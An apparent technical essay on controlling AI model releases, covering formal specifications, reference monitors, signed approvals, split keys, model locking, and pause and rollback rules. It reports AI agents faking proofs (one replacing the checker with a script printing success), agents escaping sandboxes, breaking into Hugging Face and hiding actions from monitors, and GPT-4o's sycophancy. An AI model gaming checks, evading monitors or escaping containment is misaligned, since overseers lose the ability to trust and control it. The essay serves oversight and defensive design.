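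Replaying the log alone can't reveal an unrecorded release, so the trace should include observations as well as events. If software regularly reads the digest of the weights on the servers, an unrecorded release will appear in the trace as s changing from 1 to 2 without a release event. The model doesn't allow that change, so the replay fails at that point.

### Industrial experience

Amazon is the best-known industrial user of TLA+. Its engineers have used formal specification and model checking since 2011 to keep serious but subtle bugs out of production, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). The company has made more than 100 TLA+ models, according to the abstract of *TLA+ at AWS*, a talk by Amazon engineers at the TLA+ Conference. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a more recent inside account by Brooker and Desai, describes TLA+ as central to the company's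 early approach to correctness.

A state-machine model may be more useful as documentation than as a way to find bugs. Brooker (2024) quotes a paper he co-wrote about one of Amazon's systems, whose team used TLA+ to check its understanding of its protocols, model-check them and document them. He and his co-authors thought the documentation was perhaps the most useful of the three. This seems likely to carry over to release gates, where the safety team, the engineers and the lawyers may each have a different idea of what "approved" means.

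These are Amazon's accounts of its own work, and they don't compare similar projects with and without TLA+. The company's models also describe protocols that computers carry out, whereas a release process depends partly on people.

*Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* translated ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems in aircraft, into Event-B. This example is closer to release gating in one respect, because it started from a written standard, much as a gating model would start from a release policy.

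### Specifications written by AI

Few people at an AI developer are likely to know TLA+, so the developer might have a language model write the specification. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eleven real systems. The benchmark checks whether a specification has valid syntax, runs in TLC, accepts traces from the real system, and satisfies the expected invariants.

The models of mid-2025 did well on a spinlock, a simple mechanism that lets only one thread use a resource at a time, with specifications that scored between 80% and 100% on the trace test. The models did badly on Etcd's implementation of Raft, the protocol its servers use to agree on a shared log. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got as far as the trace test, where it scored about 8%, or 15% when an agent translated the code statement by statement. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated 8.3% of the safety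 properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties, which state what must eventually happen. AI-written rules of this second kind, such as one that requires a model to be suspended after unfavorable evidence, therefore need especially careful checking.

A specification can also look excellent and be wrong. ACM SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* describes how the team asked Claude to specify Etcd's Raft. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it closely resembled the specification in the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd. A language model describing a company's release process could make the same mistake by writing a textbook approval workflow that leaves out the script everyone actually uses.

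Newer models have the same weakness. Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, had four Claude models each write one specification of the spinlock, in JavaScript. All four passed the checks for syntax, execution and invariants. Dubray then replayed 28 recorded steps from the real system:

| Model | Steps reproduced correctly |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 89.3% |
| Fable 5 | 50.0% |
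| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% |

In the replay, Fable 5's specification kept the lock closed every time a thread released it. Haiku 4.5's specification never left its starting state, so, like the machine that can't approve anything, it satisfied every invariant by never doing anything that could violate one. It matched 21.4% of the steps only because six of the 28 change nothing.

These scores come from a single attempt per model, and they depended heavily on the format Dubray required. With a simpler format, all 40 specifications of two small systems passed every test. But none of the models' 20 first attempts at Etcd's Raft in that format passed every test, because the difficulty at that scale was understanding the system rather than writing the notation.

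A release register is much simpler than Raft, so a current model could probably write a decent first draft. Some benchmark scores also understate what AI can do. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 produced a correct TLA+ specification from an English description in only 28% of 111 tasks. But 78 of the tasks required at least one exact name that the description never mentioned, so a correct specification could fail.

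AI systems can also write proofs. In the TLAPS-Bench study, GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 difficult properties of real systems, including all 15 for one cache protocol but none of the 18 for ZooKeeper, another distributed system. The proof for the release machine is far easier than any of these.

The greater worry is that the proof may be fake. Cheng and colleagues caught AI agents cheating in three ways. One agent added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Another relied on a lemma whose proof it had left out. A third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved" without checking anything. The researchers therefore made the specification read-only, tracked every lemma that a proof depended on, and ran the final check in a fresh environment with the original tools. A developer who lets an AI system verify the release machine needs the same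 precautions, particularly if that system is a version of the model awaiting release.

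## Making the approved route the only route

The repaired state machine can't release an unevaluated version, but a company's servers will load any weights file somebody gives them unless an enforcement point blocks it.

### Three requirements for a component that refuses

The US Air Force faced a similar problem more than fifty years ago, when people with different security clearances began to share computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that most systems of the time gave some protection against accidents but virtually none against deliberate attack. A hostile user who could program the machine could modify the operating system to bypass its security controls. The usual defence was to give everyone the highest clearance, which removed the threat from insiders "by definition". An AI developer does much the same if it assumes everyone with access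 to its deployment tools will follow the release policy.

Security engineers usually trace the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every request for access, to Anderson's study. As Brandes (2026) summarises the requirements in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, the mechanism should always run, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse.

The requirement that the monitor always run is probably the hardest to meet. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and some of these may be deep in the system. Similarly, controlling release requires a check on every way a bundle can reach the public. This can happen when a server loads new weights, when a router sends public traffic to a server that only staff used before,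 or when somebody edits the prompt of a running model, as an xAI employee did to the company's Grok chatbot without authorisation in 2025.

To resist tampering, the checker's code, keys and rules must be out of reach of everyone and everything it constrains, including the release team and the models. A model that works in the company's code repositories could end up with write access to the code that controls its own release. The checker should have its own repository and administrators, and no AI agent should be able to change it.

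A small checker leaves difficult judgements to the people who sign the approval and confirms that they signed. The code for confirming this is short enough that someone could prove it correct.

### One release, from build to load

Suppose the Atlas team wants to release the bundle it has been testing. The release goes like this:

1. The build system computes a digest of each part of the bundle, joins the digests together and computes a digest d of the result: d = H(H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(safeguards) ‖ H(permissions)). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and nobody knows how to construct a different bundle with the same d.
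2. The test system computes the digest of the copy it is testing, runs the tests, and signs a report containing the digest, the results and the date. It signs with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm where the report came from and that nobody has altered it.
3. The approval service evaluates the guard. If the guard is true, the service issues an approval record with the digest, the state the bundle may enter, the version of the rules, an expiry date, an identification number and the approvers' signatures.
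4. The serving system fetches the bundle and the record and makes five checks.
5. If all five pass, the serving system writes a log entry and loads the same copy that it checked.

For a bundle b and an approval record r, the five checks are:

H(b) = r.digest ∧ r.signatures are valid ∧ r.state = this server's state ∧ now ≤ r.expiry ∧ r.id ∉ revoked

| Check | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
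| Digest | An unreviewed bundle going out under an approved name | A team loosened a filter after the tests |
| Signatures | The use of a record that somebody without authority wrote or changed | The expiry date in the record is later than the one the approvers signed |
| Target state | A wider release than the approvers agreed to | The record permits internal use, but the server faces the public |
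| Expiry | A release that relies on old evidence | The approval lasted 90 days and somebody requests the load on day 120 |
| Revocation | A release after somebody withdrew the approval | Testers found a serious flaw on Tuesday and the load is on Wednesday |

The server has to compute the digest itself. If it accepts a digest that arrived with the bundle, it is only comparing two labels without checking the file. Reading a one-terabyte file at two gigabytes per second takes just over eight minutes, so teams may want to skip this step when they are in a hurry. Splitting the file into pieces and hashing them in parallel removes most of the delay.

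*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), describes a system that extends the idea to a model's history. The system arranges the digests of datasets, scripts, settings and weights in a structure with a single digest at the root, so an undocumented change to any of them changes the root digest.

The signature check also depends on a list of approvers. Anyone who can edit that list can approve anything, so "add an approver" needs a guard too. Similarly, in Schneider's model of access control, only someone with a special control right over an object can give other people rights to it.

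These checks should apply to more than public release. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists signing and integrity checks as controls for every phase from design to operation. Brandes proposes that the more an artifact can do once it is running (its authority), the stronger the controls on its identity, admission and removal should be. He scores authority and each of the three controls from 0 to 3, and no control may score lower than the artifact's authority. An artifact that runs in a sandbox without sensitive credentials has an authority of 1, and one that can affect production systems has a 3. At 3, the artifact's identity needs support beyond a version number, such as signatures, and a governed workflow must be the only way in.

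Brandes wrote the rule for software and models from outside an organisation, and no one has independently tested it yet. It still seems right for a developer's own models. Under this scoring, an internal bundle that can change company infrastructure needs the same strict checks as a public one.

### Quarantine and fail-closed promotion

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" for the models, datasets and software packages that enter an organisation's training, fine-tuning or deployment environments. Each item should arrive with signed claims that identify it by its digest and describe how it was made and how to use it safely. The gate verifies the signatures, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the item. It keeps a machine-readable record of every decision.

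In their example, a team downloads a model from a public site to fine-tune it. Nobody has signed the model, and its file format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines it and records which claims are missing and what would fix the problem, such as repackaging the model in a safer format. If the organisation then loads it in a sandbox and the model unexpectedly tries to contact the network, the decision can change to block.

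For a release gate, quarantine and block both mean that the guard is false and the bundle stays where it is. With quarantine, though, a team whose harmless bundle lacks a signature also finds out how to repair it, so the team has less reason to look for a way around the gate.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper and has no results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the gate's coverage, its delays and the work it creates for people. Coverage would be the share of an attack's steps at which at least one of the gate's policies "fires". A policy can fire without stopping anything, so the coverage figure would mean little without the gate's final decisions, which they also plan to record. They acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor (behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off). They also assume that the surrounding environment can enforce the gate's decisions,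 but enforcement is the hardest part for a developer whose staff control the servers.

Nirujan and colleagues describe several related designs. In one, by Butt and colleagues, promotion is *fail-closed*: a model moves to the next stage only if the required evidence satisfies the rules, so a failed or missing check leaves it where it is. The system applies the rules during data preparation, training, validation, release and operation, and keeps signed evidence from each stage. Another design can block promotion when evidence is missing or the system can't verify it.

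Few of the 44 studies evaluate such mechanisms over long periods in production. One examined 53,925 open-source repositories and found that developers adopt lightweight tools for tracking experiments much more often than tools for managing workflows or checking models after deployment. Developers resist tools that require them to rebuild their pipelines, and an enforcement point usually requires this. Building one therefore takes much less work before there are dozens of release scripts to replace.

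### When the checker is down

A server can do most of the five checks without a network connection. It can compute the digest, verify the signatures with a stored list of public keys, compare the state and read a clock. Only the revocation check requires fresh information. If the central service is unavailable, the server can't check whether somebody withdrew the approval an hour ago, so it should not load the bundle.

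Bundles that are already running need a different rule, because shutting down a public product after a two-second fault would be excessive. One solution is a *lease*, a permission to keep serving that expires unless the server renews it. Suppose a lease lasts an hour and the server renews it every ten minutes. When an outage starts, the lease has at least 50 minutes left, so an outage shorter than that doesn't affect users. A revocation reaches a connected server at its next renewal, within ten minutes, and a disconnected server stops within the hour.

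A lease of length L with renewals every R minutes tolerates outages of up to L − R, and a revocation takes effect within L. Longer leases make outages less disruptive but leave a dangerous model running for longer. An hour seems reasonable for a public chatbot. For a model with broad access to company systems, a few minutes would be better, even though more outages would interrupt people's work. OpenAI's Control Room is stricter than either, since it blocks every model request as soon as the service fails.

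Leases and expiry dates work only if the server's clock is right, so the people who run a server shouldn't be able to set its time on their own. Suspension also has to work when the checker is down, so servers should accept a signed stop order from a separate source. A manager who urgently needs a release during an outage should use a recorded override, because if the checker allowed every load while it was broken, there would be no record of which loads lacked approval.

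The developer should also switch off the checker from time to time and try to load a bundle. If the load succeeds, the system fails open, even if it was designed to fail closed.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

Even a perfect enforcement point can't enforce every rule. Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most security features of operating systems work this way. Such a monitor sees what has happened so far. It doesn't know what will happen later, or what would have happened in other circumstances. Schneider showed that a policy it can enforce must meet three conditions:

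- The policy judges each execution separately, without comparing it to others.
- If an execution has broken the policy so far, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop things can enforce only safety properties.

The second condition is needed because the system might never take another step. If the rule is that every release must eventually be reviewed, a monitor that allows a release risks the review never happening, but one that blocks it could be blocking a release that the rule permits. A monitor can enforce a rule that the review must come before the release, because it only has to check whether the review has already happened.

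Schneider describes the monitor itself as an automaton that runs alongside the system. Before each step, the automaton looks for a transition that matches. If it finds one, the step goes ahead, and otherwise the monitor stops the system. He writes the transitions as guarded commands, so a developer can translate the release machine almost line by line:

load v, when v ∈ A → s := v

If somebody requests version 2 and only version 1 is in A, no transition matches the request. The monitor can refuse that one request and let everything else continue, so stopping the system needn't mean shutting down the company's servers.

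A developer can also use several monitors together to enforce every monitor's policy. The weights store, the router and each server can each have a small monitor that depends only on the component it watches. Making a monitor stricter never breaks a safety property, but it can also block harmless actions, and the strictest monitor blocks every release.

The first condition matters for theft of weights. "Nobody copies the weights file to an unapproved machine" is a safety property, but "Nobody can learn about the weights from the model's answers" isn't, because it depends on what the answers would have been with different weights, and a monitor has access only to the answers the model gave. A developer can still make such leaks less likely by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a limit on how many answers each customer gets, but this will also affect honest customers.

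### Events that nobody can forbid

There are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the system, because time keeps passing. If the limit is set in execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting execution.

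Control theorists had already studied the general problem. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, separate a system, which produces events spontaneously, from the supervisor that tries to control it. In their theory, the supervisor can only disable controllable events, and it can't force any event to happen. Their first example is a machine that can be idle, working or down. A supervisor might be able to prevent the machine from starting a job, but it can't prevent a breakdown.

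Let L be the set of event sequences that can physically occur and K the set that the rules permit, where both sets include the beginnings of all their sequences. A supervisor can enforce exactly K only if K is *controllable*. For every sequence s and every uncontrollable event u:

s ∈ K ∧ su ∈ L ⟹ su ∈ K

In other words, no permitted history can be one uncontrollable event away from a violation. If K fails this test, the supervisor has to enforce a stricter set. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduce the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable subset of K.

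Theft of weights shows how strict this condition can be. Suppose the rule is that nobody ever runs Atlas without approval, and the possible events are "train", "steal" and "run the stolen copy". The developer controls only the first. After "train" and "steal", the thief can run the model without approval, so K isn't controllable. Permitting only histories without theft doesn't help, because the supervisor can't forbid theft once the weights exist. The largest controllable subset of K contains no histories with training, so a supervisor can guarantee the rule only by never permitting training.

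That conclusion is too strong as practical advice, since the theory doesn't account for how likely a theft is. But it does show where the effort should go. A release gate can't do anything about a copy on someone else's computer, so the developer has to either make copying itself controllable, for example by keeping the weights in a store that accepts requests only from approved servers, or make a stolen copy useless.

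Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) extend Schneider's theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action it can prevent.

A monitor can enforce some rules about time but not others. For example, it can enforce a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure by counting ticks and blocking logins until enough have passed. Another rule requires the system to deliver every request within three time units. The system breaks this rule when a fourth tick passes without a delivery, and the monitor can't prevent this because it can't block a tick.

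The same test works for rules about a model:

| Rule | What breaks it | Can a monitor prevent the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No bundle enters public release without approval | A load or a change of routing | Yes, if every load and every change of routing goes through it |
| Reviewers decide within 30 days | The end of day 30 | No, but it can report the breach |
| No bundle serves users after its approval expires | Answering a request | Yes, by refusing requests after the expiry date |
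| Someone investigates a serious alert within an hour | The end of the hour | No |
| A model with an uninvestigated alert answers nothing after an hour | Answering a request | Yes |
| No unapproved machine receives the weights | A copy from the store | Yes, if the store is the only way to reach the weights |
| No outsider runs stolen weights | A thief starting the model | No |

As in the two rules about alerts, a developer should pair each deadline for people with a limit on what the model may do if they miss it. Software can't make a person investigate an alert, but it can stop the model if nobody has. The same applies to staff changes. After the head of safety resigns, the checker can refuse any approval signed with her key.

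Basin and colleagues prove that software can decide whether a rule is enforceable if a finite-state machine can express it, and they show how to generate the enforcement mechanism automatically. The decision can take a very long time for large machines, but it should be quick for a release machine with a few states.

### Software checks, split keys and locked chips

The five checks on the server are software, so the developer has to trust whoever administers that software. Encrypting the stored weights can reduce this dependence, because a server without the key can't run them, even if its software contains no checks. The protection then depends on who holds the key.

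A *split key* is divided between several people, usually by a method called secret sharing. For example, three people can each hold a share of the key, so that any two of them can recover it. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random number, say 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, which is f(0). One point reveals nothing about the key, because each possible key gives exactly one line through that point. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits, and a curve with more coefficients can require three people, or ten, to recover the key.

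Requiring any three of five people to release a model is usually better than requiring three specific people. If each person is independently available 90% of the time, three specific people are all available about 73% of the time, while at least three of five are available about 99% of the time. However, requiring any three of five also means that more groups of three could release the model against company policy.

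Three signatures on an approval record have no effect unless a server checks them, whereas with split keys the server can't run the model at all without enough shares. But once the key holders have decrypted the weights into a server's memory, they no longer control what happens to them. Staff also need readable weights for research and internal use, well before public release. So split keys protect stored copies and control when somebody first decrypts them, but the serving software still has to enforce expiry and the target state.

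Secret sharing is decades old, but using it to authorise the release of AI models is still a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that several parties might have to authorise a release jointly, as an advanced form of "model locking".

In basic model locking, AI chips encrypt the weights during training, making them unreadable outside authorised hardware. Researchers can still train and test the model, but to deploy it or move it elsewhere they need a decryption key from an oversight body, such as a regulator or a group of safety evaluators. A thief with neither the key nor an authorised chip would be unable to run a stolen copy.

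Nobody can buy chips that do this yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the research to take one to five years, and governments would have to require the chips for high-risk training. They also note that locking doesn't stop the developer from misusing the model internally. This is a serious gap because the move to internal deployment has no gate.

They also consider offline licensing, which is much closer to being ready for use. Each licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip needs a new one. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a firmware update within about a year, but this version would be fairly easy to tamper with.

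Some existing processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area whose contents the rest of the machine can't read or change. It can produce an *attestation*, a signed measurement of the code it has loaded, which outsiders can compare with the value they expect. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a working prototype built on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. A reference monitor inside the protected environment checks an AI agent's actions against a list of permitted actions and blocks any that aren't on it. The paper reports an overhead of less than 1%.

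KNOX checks agents' actions rather than model releases, but its signed evidence includes a digest of the weights. An auditor could use the same technique to confirm which bundle a server is running without relying on the developer's log. Anyone who accepts the evidence has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the design doesn't cover attackers with physical access to the machine. KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with regulations, which conflicts with the requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse. A release checker doesn't need a language model for this if people make the judgements before they sign.

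| Mechanism | What it can refuse | Whom the developer or auditor must still trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software check | A load, a change of routing or a request | Administrators of the servers and the checker | In use for research tasks at OpenAI; most published promotion gates are designs or prototypes |
| Split keys | Decryption of stored weights | The key holders, and everyone with access to the decrypted weights | Established method; a proposal for authorising model releases |
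| Monitor in a trusted execution environment | An agent's action, and potentially a load | The chip's manufacturer, and everyone with physical access | Hardware on sale; KNOX is a prototype for agents |
| Model locking | Use of the weights outside authorised chips | The chip's manufacturer, the oversight body, and the developer during internal use | Proposal |

A developer can already put the five checks on every server, encrypt stored weights and split the key for its most capable models, without waiting for locked chips. Attestation is worth adding wherever the hardware supports it, because it lets people outside the serving team detect when a server is running the wrong weights.

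## Pausing, rolling back and withdrawing a model

Every server could make all five checks correctly and still run a dangerous model, because the people who approved it can be wrong. When new evidence shows that they were wrong, the developer has to stop the model, choose a replacement and decide whether the stopped model may ever return to service.

### Three ways to stop

Suspension, rollback and withdrawal all take a bundle out of service, but a register that used a single "deactivate" event for all three would have to apply the same guard to each.

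| Event | Guard | Effect | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | An authorised person or monitor asks for it | The servers stop running the bundle, and its approval record stops being valid | A new approval record |
| Roll back | The earlier bundle has a valid approval that nobody has revoked | The servers switch to the earlier bundle, and the faulty one is suspended | A new approval record for the faulty bundle |
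| Withdraw | A signed decision gives the reasons and a plan for affected users | The bundle never serves users again | None |

The guards differ because the mistakes have different consequences. An unnecessary suspension may interrupt service for a few hours, while a careless rollback can expose every user to an old flaw again. An unnecessary withdrawal is permanent, and customers may have built products on that exact version. Withdrawal can have a slow guard because suspension will already have stopped the harm.

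### Why stopping needs less evidence than starting

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Running a dangerous model for another hour does harm H, and pausing a safe one for an hour costs C. Running it is worthwhile only if the expected harm is smaller than the expected cost of an unnecessary pause:

pH < (1 − p)C, so p < C/(C + H)

If H is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%. The developer should then stop a model that has a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though it is very probably safe. Reviewers should also be at least 99% confident that a model is safe before they start it. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to run the model.

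C is larger when people depend on the model. Cutting off a hospital's assistant mid-shift could make it very large, though having a good earlier version to roll back to reduces it. A low bar for stopping also produces false alarms, and staff who see many of them may start to dismiss alerts. It's better to fix the monitor than to require more proof before anyone may stop a model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Even allowing for hindsight, agents coordinating their movement through a company's network would surely have met a 1% threshold.

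### Adding revoked versions to the machine

The repaired machine for Atlas records the current version v, the evaluated versions P, the approved versions A and the served version s, but it can't take an approval back. A fifth variable, R, fixes this by holding the revoked versions. The invariants become:

A ⊆ P

s = none ∨ (s ∈ A ∧ s ∉ R)

Evaluate, approve and fine-tune stay as they were. Release gets a stronger guard, and there are three new events.

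| Event | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release | v ∈ A ∧ v ∉ R | s := v |
| Roll back to t | t ∈ A ∧ t ∉ R | s := t |
| Revoke t | t ≠ s | R := R ∪ {t} |
| Switch off | None | s := none |

The proof is that release and rollback can only choose a version that is in A and outside R, revoke can't act on the version that the servers are running, and switching off sets s to "none". Rollback needs the clause t ∉ R because A still contains every version that was ever approved. Without it, an engineer could bring back a version that the company had revoked.

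Switching off may look unnecessary, since rollback already removes a faulty version. Suppose the designer leaves it out. The developer revokes version 1 because of a flaw, then finds the same flaw in version 2, which came from fine-tuning version 1:

v = 2, P = {1, 2}, A = {1, 2}, R = {1}, s = 2

Rolling back to version 1 is impossible because it is in R, and version 2 can't be revoked while the servers are running it. Removing the guard that blocks the revocation wouldn't help, since version 2 would then be revoked but still in service. The only remedy is to make, evaluate, approve and release version 3. If the review takes ten working days, version 2 stays in public use with a known flaw for two weeks.

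A model checker can easily miss this dead end. Both invariants are true throughout, and TLC's search for deadlocks finds nothing either, because the team can always run another evaluation. The designer has to ask about it directly, with a statement that there is always another version to fall back on:

s = none ∨ ∃t ∈ A : t ∉ R ∧ t ≠ s

A state machine can reach a dead end after only three steps (evaluate, approve, release), because a developer's first release has no earlier version to roll back to. Adding an event that switches the model off and does not depend on any other version removes the dead end in every case.

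Someone can still switch version 2 off and release it again a minute later on its old approval. That may be acceptable after routine maintenance, but not after a safety alarm, so suspending a model should switch it off and revoke its approval at the same time.

In this small machine, entries never leave R, which suits withdrawal but not suspension. A real register can solve this by storing approval record IDs in R instead of version numbers. The old record then stays revoked permanently, and the model can return only with a new approval record.

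### Two deadlines for an alert

In August 2026, OpenAI set a deadline for dealing with alerts, and in September it recommended another. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the activity stops an hour after it surfaces.

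This puts the burden of proof in the right place. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. But the pause depends on people doing what the company expects of them.

The September guidelines add an automatic step. According to 卜, a training run should pause by itself if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

| | August rule | September guideline |
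|---|---|---|
| What avoids the pause | Proof that the alert is false | An acknowledgement |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes | A set limit |
| Who or what pauses the activity | The teams | Software |

The September guideline covers an engineer who is asleep, but not one who clicks "acknowledge" and then spends the afternoon working out what happened. An incident eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines shows that this gap matters.

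On 20 September, a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and used it to reach an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The automatic pause in the September guidelines wouldn't have applied, because someone had acknowledged the alert quickly. The August rule would have applied, assuming it covered this alert, and the run continued for about two hours past that rule's deadline.

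A developer can combine the two rules. A timer starts with the alert, and only a signed finding that the alert is false can cancel the timer. If the timer runs out, software pauses the run.

The pause shouldn't depend on a shutdown command succeeding. A lease on the run would stop the run even if the command failed, as long as the developer regularly tests the lease on real training runs.

### The halt in September and the restart in October

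OpenAI responded to the incident by suspending work on its most capable models as a group. Its treatment of the model that had reached the chatbot was closer to a withdrawal. TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume training that model and will instead start a fresh run with additional alignment improvements.

Accounts of what OpenAI paused differ slightly. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. TechSpot describes the suspension as covering training, evaluations and the use of these models with tools. The difference matters to anyone enforcing the pause, because under the narrower version staff could still chat with a model that had no tools.

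This was the company's second pause in less than three months. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. The September escape was the first unauthorised internet access it had reported since announcing those improvements on 18 August. Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in early July, when OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses its agents had exploited and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The break-in followed later that month. In both cases OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but others remained.

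So a guard on resuming should ask for more than a repair. Here is one for a suspended training run:

cause.found ∧ fix.passed ∧ redteam.date > fix.date ∧ redteam.open = 0 ∧ approval.date > redteam.date

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses, and redteam.open is the number of unresolved serious findings. The last clause prevents reuse of the old approval, since its signers hadn't seen this evidence. After a false alarm, satisfying the first two clauses means explaining why the monitor was wrong and correcting it, which could take an hour.

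OpenAI's published conditions came fairly close to this. Kahn reports that the company would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done additional red-teaming. It then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how its own services were set up. With these, the agents could escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. If OpenAI had closed only the original gap, those routes would still have been open when training restarted.

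Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI says that agents could not trivially exploit any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult exploits, and the agents people worry about are the ones that can manage them. OpenAI has continued the attacks since then, and by November it was continuously having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

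Outsiders have a harder time knowing whether the repairs work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found several other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. When a pause follows a serious escape, at least one person who signs the new approval should be from outside the company and have tested the fix.

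### GPT-4o, a faulty update that passed its checks

The pauses of 2026 concerned models in development, but in April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse a change to a public product. An update had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

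The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI had put the new version through every gate. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these few impressions against the good numbers and launched. Its early explanation was that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

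The testers' doubts had no formal role in the launch decision. A guard could require that no tester has an unresolved objection, so that a named person has to answer each objection before the launch. OpenAI later moved in this direction by promising to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good.

Sunday night's change to the prompt created a new release bundle. Under the rules for Atlas, an emergency fix like this would have to wait for a review while the faulty version kept running. The developer can avoid this by immediately rolling back to the old bundle, which is already approved, and reviewing the new prompt afterwards. That only works if rolling back takes minutes rather than a day.

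### A staged rollout

Releasing a new version to a small share of users first can reduce the harm from a fault that the developer's tests miss. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with Atlas, and a new version has a fault that appears in 1 of every 10,000.

| Share of conversations on the new version | Conversations a day | Faulty conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 |
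| 10% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

Finding the fault takes longer at 1%. If there are ten faulty conversations a day and users report one in 20, the chance of at least one report is about 40% on the first day (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 97% over a week. At full release the developer would get around 50 reports on the first day, but 1,000 people would already have had a faulty conversation. If the rollback then took 24 hours, as it did for GPT-4o, another 1,000 people would be affected, compared with ten at the 1% stage.

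One report among thousands of ordinary complaints is easy to overlook, so the developer should compare the complaint rate among the 1% of users who have the new version with the rate among those who still have the old one. The 1% should be a random sample, because volunteers and trusted testers may never have the kind of conversation that goes wrong.

Each increase in the share needs its own guard. "The version has been at 1% for seven days" is a poor guard because it becomes true even if monitoring was off all week. A better guard also requires that monitoring was on and someone has examined the reports.

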